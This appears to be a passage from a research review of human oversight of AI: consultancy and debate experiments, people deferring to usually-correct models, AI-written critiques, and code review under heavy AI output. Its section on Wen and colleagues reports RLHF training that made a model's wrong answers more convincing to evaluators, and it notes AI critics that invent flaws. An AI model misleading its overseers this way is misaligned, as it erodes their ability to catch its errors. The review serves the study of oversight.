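*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The important difference is that the models people use are usually right.

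Making the adviser wrong half the time gives experimenters as many wrong answers as right ones, so they can measure how judges handle each. But it also removes the main reason to defer, because a judge who knows that the adviser's answer was chosen by coin flip has no track record to trust. Such an experiment can show whether an argument is misleading, but not how often the same judge would accept it from an AI with an excellent reputation.

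The fixed error rate also makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time when it chooses its own answers. If judges are right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with a single adviser, debate is much better than consultancy, but judges would be right more often if they always accepted the AI's own answer. An oversight procedure meant to produce more accurate answers therefore has to beat simple deference.

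*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of consultancy across nine tasks, using language models in place of human judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong advisers, so their approval would provide almost no useful training signal.

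Kenton and colleagues then gave the adviser an opponent. Judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, so overall accuracy was no better and sometimes worse. Reputation cannot explain why judges had gone along with wrong advisers, because the judges had no extra reason to trust them. Kenton and colleagues had only picked out the ordinary consultancy sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. A more likely explanation is that models choose wrong answers themselves on hard questions, which a weaker judge is also likely to get wrong.

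### Consulting a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied how people respond to an adviser they have reason to trust. In their first experiment, 192 people from an online recruitment platform each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with a model and then revised their probabilities. The instructions said the model was right most of the time. Each person's four questions included exactly one that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly beforehand.

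Participants talked to GPT-3.5, according to the methods section, the appendix and the conference version of the paper. One introductory passage in the extended version names GPT-4 instead, apparently by mistake. The second experiment did use GPT-4.

Participants were right 55 percent of the time before consulting the model and 71 percent afterward. The model alone scored 75 percent, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Telling half of them about a possible bonus made no detectable difference.

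On the questions that the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants gave the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. The other 120 participants were wrong or undecided. Given the overall accuracy of 71 percent, participants must have accepted about 82 percent of the model's right answers and up to 63 percent of its wrong ones, an approval gap of roughly 0.2. The model did not cause all of the participants' errors, since people who start close to chance would get many of these questions wrong anyway.

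Recchia and colleagues isolated the model's influence by measuring how far people moved toward its answer in log-odds, the logarithm of an answer's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Participants moved by 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50 percent would therefore end up giving the model's answer a probability of 82 percent if it was right and 69 percent if it was wrong.

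Some movement toward wrong answers is reasonable. Someone who knows only that an adviser is right three times in four should raise their confidence in its answer from 50 to 75 percent, a change of 1.10 in log-odds. Participants moved less than that toward wrong answers and more toward right ones. Their conversations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough to beat the model.

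### Arguments for both sides

Before talking to the model, half the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. This made the model less persuasive: they moved toward its preferred answer by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the other half. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

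Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments worsened calibration, the match between people's stated probabilities and how often they were right. The Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. Recchia and colleagues point out that the people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right. Deference can therefore improve calibration, as long as the model stays reliable.

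The arguments did not clearly improve participants' accuracy, but they may still have made them better overseers. The model gave three right answers for every wrong one, so if participants' acceptance rate fell by 15 percentage points for wrong answers and 5 points for right ones, their accuracy would stay the same while the approval gap widened by 10 points. That wider gap would make their verdicts more useful for training.

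### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions in much the same four fields over several weeks. Participants estimated the answer to each question, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated again. They then searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions.

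After roughly 16 hours of searching per person, the participants were right 74 percent of the time without the suggested questions and 73 percent with them. Neither group beat simple deference. Specialists reviewed the suggested questions for the cases GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39 percent would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Searching made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the experiment, in which they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Many reasoned that the AI must be right because they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

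Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim did not support the conclusion. For example, a lawyer can state a rule of evidence correctly but apply it to the wrong case.

The participants may have been reasoning sensibly, but they seem to have overestimated how likely they were to find an error. Failing to find a contradiction is a good reason to trust an answer if the search would probably have found one, though someone who reasons this way can still be unlucky on a single question. Across all the wrong answers, however, people who weigh evidence correctly should become less confident on average, and these participants became more confident. Only 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, so a few especially misleading questions could have greatly affected the result.

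Ten other people answered the same questions using the internet but no AI. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50 and 58 percent. GPT-4 may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to the group at random.

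Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Carro and colleagues' later experiment is not such a test, because its single adviser also argued for assigned answers. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only two simple procedures, neither of them a full debate, and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

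### How closely these judges resemble experts

Few of the people in these experiments had expert knowledge of the questions, mostly by design. Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts, and Recchia and colleagues chose questions that are hard without specialist training. Kenton and colleagues had no human judges at all. In the experiments with hidden stories, the only experts were the advisers who had read them. Bowman and colleagues wanted participants who knew less than the model, so they excluded the best performer in each of their groups. Those two had scored 84 and 89 percent without help and would have been the most informative participants for studying experts.

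Some of the judges were skilled at evaluating arguments. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were competitive debaters, and the better half of the group were right in at least 90 percent of the human debates they judged. Dishonest human advisers still fooled the group often, so this skill did not make it safe to rely on a lone adviser. The study had no untrained judges for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much the judges' experience protected them.

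Of the 116 participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, including those who worked without AI, 16 had professional experience in medicine, ten had professional experience in law and three had learned an artificial language. Among those who saw GPT-4's answers, none of these backgrounds had a detectable effect on the probability that people gave to the right answer. But the analysis looked for an effect across all four fields together, so it could have missed a surgeon who spotted every error about surgery but also answered three times as many questions about law and the artificial language Lojban.

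Experts also come to a question with opinions, which Michael and colleagues' judges did not, so the COVID-19 experiment is more relevant here. Judges with mainstream beliefs were right 65.5 percent of the time before hearing from a single adviser who disagreed with them, and 52.6 percent afterward. Although these judges started out better informed, the adviser talked some of them out of correct views. They were not experts, however, and someone who knows why a claim is true may be harder to sway than someone who has only heard that it is.

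Recchia and colleagues think the bias they found might not carry over to expert judges, because experts can check answers more easily. That is plausible for errors an expert can recognize. It is less clear that expertise would keep people from treating a fruitless search as confirmation, since experts also have to decide when they have looked hard enough. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people like the two who scored 90 and 88 percent with web search alone, showing them the AI's answer on half of a new set of questions, and measuring whether they still caught its mistakes.

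## Experiments with AI-written critiques

An overseer working with an AI critic has a narrower job than one judging a debate. The critic usually lists flaws and links each one to a specific passage. The overseer checks the comments one by one, discards the wrong ones and decides whether the remaining flaws justify rejecting the output.

The method depends on flaws being easier to check than to find. A programmer might take an hour to discover that a function crashes when given an empty list. Once a critic points this out, the programmer can confirm it in seconds by running the function on one. Other flaws are harder to confirm. If a critic objects that a medical summary gives too much weight to one trial, the overseer has to know the other trials to judge the objection.

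Overseers who don't check a critic's comments may accept flaws it invented. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, includes confident, specific criticisms of figures the systems never received.

Overseers may also take the absence of reported flaws as a sign that the output is sound. Suppose an expert working alone finds half of all serious flaws and a critic independently finds 40 percent. An expert who reads the whole output and also checks the critic's list will find 70 percent. One who checks only the list will find at most 40 percent, fewer than when working alone. If the critic finds 80 percent, checking only the list is better than working alone, but the expert will still miss every flaw the critic missed.

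Experiments on critiques have measured how many flaws overseers find, how often their final verdict is correct, and how many wrong outputs they approve. One of these measures can improve while another stays the same. For example, an overseer who would reject a report for one error will still reject it after finding nine more. Or suppose an overseer judges 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, and approves 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. A critic then makes the overseer stricter, and they approve only 30 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. They now approve half as many wrong outputs, but their verdicts are correct 70 percent of the time in both cases.

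### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. They asked labelers, people paid to evaluate text, to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

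Labelers with the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than those without them. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model, and they edited only 15 percent of the critiques they adopted. To find out whether labelers were accepting invented flaws, Saunders and colleagues included summaries in which another labeler had deliberately hidden an error, and had that labeler judge the results.

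| Summaries with a hidden error | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the hidden error | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques clearly helped labelers, although more than half still missed the hidden error. With critiques, labelers reported more flaws, and the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

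It is less clear that the critiques improved the labelers' verdicts. Labelers gave model-written summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 with critiques and 5.6 without. The lower ratings are more accurate only if the extra flaws labelers found with critiques matter, and the largest increase was in minor flaws. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to compare answers and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Individual labelers became more accurate with critiques written by people, but the improvement with model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance.

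Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the model could tell that a summary was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw. Its yes-or-no judgments were better than its critiques at picking out good summaries, and the gap did not clearly close in larger models. A critic may therefore list no flaws in an output that the same model would judge to be flawed, so an empty critique is not a reliable sign that the output is good. Developers could also show overseers the yes-or-no judgment, but it would not identify a specific flaw for them to check.

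Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. This trend is encouraging for oversight of more capable systems, though Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect it to hold in general.

### Programmers reviewing code with CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on more skilled work. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to review short Python programs written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up in manuals.

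To create programs with known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques from people and models without knowing who had written each one.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on this code, and 63 percent of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because the bugs were hard or because they didn't know a particular software library. If so, more thorough reviewers could narrow the gap, and McAleese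 and colleagues expect that some people could outperform the models.

In another part of the study, contractors started from CriticGPT's list and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted some, so they weren't simply deferring. Their critiques were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The critiques included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors improved the critiques mostly by removing false claims. They added comments less often, either because they thought the list was complete or because they could find nothing else.

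When an AI critic lists more problems, it misses fewer bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it flagged a problem, a contractor checked the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24 percent comes only from answers it had flagged. There was also no answer key, so some contractors may have accepted invented problems.

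This research measured the flaws that people and models found, not whether contractors approved or rejected the right programs. Every program in the main tests had a known bug, so the results can't show how often a critique would lead someone to reject working code.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Overseers most need critics to catch errors that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such errors more common. Evaluators without an AI critic judged a model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

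For reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programs, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The programmers could run the code and write their own tests. The models trained on automatic substitutes for human verdicts, which would have been too expensive to collect throughout training.

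| Task and training signal | Time allowed | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, model of judgments on this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The programmers checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a programmer wrote, while some from the trained model passed every test. The trained model's code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that programmers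 look for first.

These evaluators were misled without deferring to the model. They had no reason to trust one version of it over the other, and the programmers ran their own checks. However, results from ten students with ten minutes each are weak evidence about senior engineers, and Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later cast doubt on how the training produced this effect. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and reran part of the training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the automatic judge never saw the story. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

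Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the general preference signal, using the full stories and a newer model. This time, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as reward rose. The original result therefore depended on other details as well as the cuts. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

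The result for programs is better supported. About a third of the problem descriptions had been cut, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write in their longer account of the check that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply in the same account that such cuts are common in training software, and that withholding the story imitated people who have no time to read it.

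The human measurements still show that wrong answers can become more convincing to people who are trying to catch them. But they are poor evidence that well-run training has this effect, or of how large the effect would be.

Critics could develop the same fault and learn to describe imaginary bugs persuasively, since CriticGPT's training also used contractors' ratings. Inserting real bugs offers some protection, because raters can then compare the critique with a description of at least one true error.

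### Experts and models on annotated flaws

An overseer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason and still get credit for a correct verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of long solutions in which experts marked and described the errors. The collection covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban. Researchers can use the experts' notes to check whether an overseer found the actual flaw.

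Recchia and colleagues compared eight language models with human experts on several of the datasets. The verdict score below, called F1, reaches its maximum of 1 when a reviewer approves all the correct material and nothing else. In the surgery and Lojban tests, reviewers judged individual sentences.

| Material and human reviewers | Verdict score, experts | Verdict score, best model | Flaws correctly identified, experts | Flaws correctly identified, best model |
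|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, one clinician | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery, majority vote of three clinicians | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban, one expert | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether programs work, programmers | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60% | 77% |

The experts roughly matched the best model on surgery and Lojban but did much worse on the medical exam questions. A single clinician is a weak benchmark there because several clinicians had jointly decided the right answers. Comparing experts with the best of eight models also slightly favors the models. On the other hand, the strongest models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and current models are considerably more capable. For mathematics and graduate-level science, the "expert" comparison came from o3 with access to both the correct and the flawed solution,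 not from a person.

The verdict score does not measure how many wrong outputs the experts approved, and it can be high partly because there were few errors to catch. Of the 222 medical solutions, 62 were correct, so a reviewer who approved every one would score 0.44, not far below the clinician's 0.55. In the surgery test, 129 of the experts' 168 sentences were correct, so approving all of them would score 0.87.

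Both people and models struggled with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40 percent of these cases and the human experts in 26 percent. The experts often disagreed about what the flaw was, so some of these failures may reflect ambiguity. Still, a reviewer who checks only conclusions would miss such errors, which resemble the one in the fly study, where an AI agent got an acceptable number by an invalid method.

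The results of this comparison suggest that experts will often receive critiques describing flaws they would not have found themselves. Because nobody in the comparison reviewed a solution with a critique, the results don't show whether experts can tell real flaws from invented ones.

### Qualified reviewers with and without AI critiques

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed programs containing planted problems under three conditions: without help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a list that correctly named every planted problem. The experimenters told them that this list also came from an AI.

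Developers kept 89 percent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Many of those issues may have been real, so this figure does not measure overreliance. More worryingly, developers with an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those working alone commented on many different parts of a program. Developers with the review reported more minor issues than unaided developers, but not a greater number of serious ones.

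Even the complete list saved the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They therefore seem to have checked the AI's comments but searched less for problems it had left out, which advice to verify every comment would not fix.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors in the AI's feedback itself. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated each video alone on a five-point scale. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that some scores were deliberately false.

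The experts tended to agree less with the false scores than with sound ones, but not reliably. If one false and one sound score were chosen at random, the false one would get less agreement about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The analysis is based on only 26 planted errors, nine of excessive praise and 17 of excessive criticism.

That figure does not show how many of the false scores the experts accepted. Rating the videos first may have helped the experts notice the errors, but Dong and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

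The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw AI feedback that had not been altered. Some of that improvement could have come from considering the same video a second time, and the study had no group that did so without the AI. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, which may have made both the AI and the experts who followed it look more accurate.

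Shared critiques can also make reviewers less independent of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns that such critiques may anchor reviewers' judgments. In its small trial, four people rated a submission to ICLR, a major AI conference, after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

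One paper and four people are too few to establish that effect, and there is no correct rating to compare either set against. The reviewers may have agreed more closely because the critique helped them all notice the same real problems. But if the critique missed a serious flaw, all four might miss it too.

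## Code review: experiments and repository records

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program. Its author submits the altered lines with a short description, and automated tests usually run on the changed program. A reviewer, normally another developer on the project, reads the change and then approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions. After approval, a developer merges it into the program. Reviewers look for bugs and check that the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. Most are skilled programmers and experienced reviewers, though they may know little about the part of the program they are reviewing.

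AI strains this process partly because developers who use it submit more changes, and larger ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the number of pull requests roughly tripled between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. AI-written code also tends to look tidy whether or not it is right, so reviewers can infer little about its logic from its neatness.

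### Labels that name an AI as the author

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers treat code differently when a label names an AI as its author. The participants were 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations, with an average of seven years' experience. They reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

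Participants spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label. On one complex 25-line passage they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60 percent. The label made little difference on very short passages, and it did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between stops. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labeled code without reading it more thoroughly.

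That may be too pessimistic. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace has checked it more than someone who reads it once, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. In their own experiment, they planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic but did not assess whether participants found them, so the results can't show whether the extra time helped.

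In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they reviewed labeled and unlabeled code in the same way. The other 12 said they looked for different things depending on the label. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If an AI writes tidy code that is sometimes wrong, the more trusting reviewers are concentrating on the aspects least likely to have problems.

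Knowing that an AI wrote the code may also make people more careful. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 28 students check and repair buggy code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with or without telling them where it came from. Students who knew did better. They also seemed to search the code more, using code-tracing tools an average of 4.6 times compared with 2.8, although that difference could be due to chance. But the participants were students, and being asked to repair the code already gave them a reason to expect bugs.

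*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. The revision carried either a human or an AI label, and the code varied in complexity. The label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions. The paper also describes an older experiment with 37 students, who accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author.

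These results are evidence against the idea that developers approve code simply because an AI wrote it. They are weaker evidence about whether developers defer to a system they know well. Developers have no track record by which to judge an AI with an unfamiliar or generic name, but they may have good reason to trust a model they have used every day for a year. None of these experiments varied how reliable participants had found the AI to be.

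In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers can therefore let more errors through without trusting the code's author any more than before. That is worrying if AI leads developers to submit larger changes, which are often harder to follow.

### Explanations that raised trust and agreement differently

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people accept or reject nine real changes from an open-source collection of algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Each participant reviewed three changes with only the recommendation, three with the AI's reasons as well, and the other three with the recommendation, the reasons and notes on particular lines of code.

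| What participants saw | Stated trust, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the AI's | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Participants trusted the AI most when they saw the notes, but agreed with it most often when they saw only its reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the notes gave people more to object to. For example, one participant rejected the AI's recommendation after noticing that its argument contradicted it. This explanation is plausible, but the drop in agreement from 89 to 77 percent was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A bug in the task-assignment software also made some changes more likely to appear with some kinds of explanation.

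The AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision. Judged by those decisions, following the AI was never a mistake, so the experiment could measure under-reliance but not overreliance. Participants went against a third of the recommendations when they saw no reasons, about a tenth when they saw only the reasons, and just under a quarter when they saw both the reasons and the notes. Reasons might have increased agreement just as much if the recommendations had been wrong.

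The participants were also less expert than Khojah and colleagues' practitioners. Gao and colleagues recruited them through an online platform. About half worked as developers, and participants rated their own Python skill at 3.2 out of 5 on average.

### The evidence reviewers ask for

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each person matching questions about how they review human-written and AI-written changes. More than half had developed software for over seven years, and 78 percent had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they regarded as mainly AI-written.

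| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If one part remains uncertain: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If one part remains uncertain: block approval until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

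Overall, 61 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. They were more likely to run or inspect tests for difficult logic in those changes, but less likely to treat tests as sufficient. These answers are compatible because an AI may also have written the tests. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

Reviewers were also less inclined to ask someone to clarify difficult logic when AI had written the change. While 71 percent said they would ask the author of a human-written change, only 50 percent said they would ask the person who had prompted the AI. That person may not understand the code, and some respondents said they could not appeal to the author's intent when no human had written it.

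Experienced developers and reviewers reported about the same loss of trust in AI-written changes as less experienced ones. People who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller loss, but this difference may be due to chance.

These answers describe the opposite of deference, but they are self-reports, and Rahman and colleagues did not observe any reviews. Self-reports can differ from behavior, as they did among Khojah and colleagues' participants. One test manager reported paying little attention to AI-written code unless there was time to spare, yet spent longer on the labeled code than on the unlabeled code. Other participants said they reviewed labeled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they took longer.

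A reviewer may also intend to reason through every critical case but not have time. Of the survey respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 27 percent mentioned the size or number of the changes.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied what reviewers do under this pressure by analyzing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI, and each active developer submitted about 44 a month, up from 21.

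| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed reviews and to have approved the extra pull requests without comment.

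A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the problems. But a reviewer who sees the AI's comments first may look mainly at the parts of the code it commented on, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did. AI help of this kind is common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89 percent said they checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid.

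The records do not suggest that reviewers treated AI-written changes more leniently than human-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, changes with the company's AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it. The labeled changes received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. The decline in detailed review therefore looks more like a response to volume than special trust in AI. The comparison is limited because He and colleagues could not see how the company assigned the label, and few changes lacked it by the end of the study period.

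He and colleagues also found that AI raised output about equally for developers across seniority levels, except for managers, who gained more. They did not compare how junior and senior developers reviewed code, so the study can't show whether senior developers reviewed it more carefully.

### Why reversions are a weak measure of missed errors

When a merged change causes trouble, a developer can revert it by submitting another pull request that undoes it. If lighter review had let many more bad changes through, reversions should have become more common, but they fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

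Developers revert a change only if they learn of a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best way to deal with it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted. Once other code depends on a change, repairing it is usually easier than removing it.

Bug fixes could reveal some of the errors that reversions miss. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after developers merged an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss fixes by other developers and bugs that took longer to appear.

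A more basic problem with using reversions to study deference is that they depend on how many errors authors make as well as how many reviewers catch. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 30, so 20 get through. A year later, AI has improved and only 30 changes in 1,000 contain a serious error, but hurried reviewers catch nine, so 21 get through. The reversion rate would barely change, even though reviewers now accept 70 percent of the bad changes instead of 40 percent.

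The software in this example is about as reliable for the company's customers as before, but the change matters a great deal for oversight because reviewers would give much less protection if a later model made more errors or more harmful ones. To detect the change, a company would have to know how many errors reached its reviewers, for example by planting some or by having someone thoroughly recheck a random sample.

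### Open-source reviewers over time

Public projects record the same reviewers judging AI agents' work repeatedly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 percent in the later half. Most of the other reviews contained only comments. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent.

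In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose. The increase in approvals for agents followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that better AI agents were not the whole explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the effect of experience remains after adjusting for the size of the code change.

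Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them toward approval, or they fell into the habit of not looking closely. Yu and colleagues favor habit, combined with workload, because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting their work just as closely.

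That argument is not convincing, because a reviewer who has good reason to expect fewer errors also has good reason to spend less time looking for them. Good code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read every line. With experience, a developer who both instructs an agent and reviews its work may also learn to give it better instructions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, which they would need to separate justified trust from carelessness.

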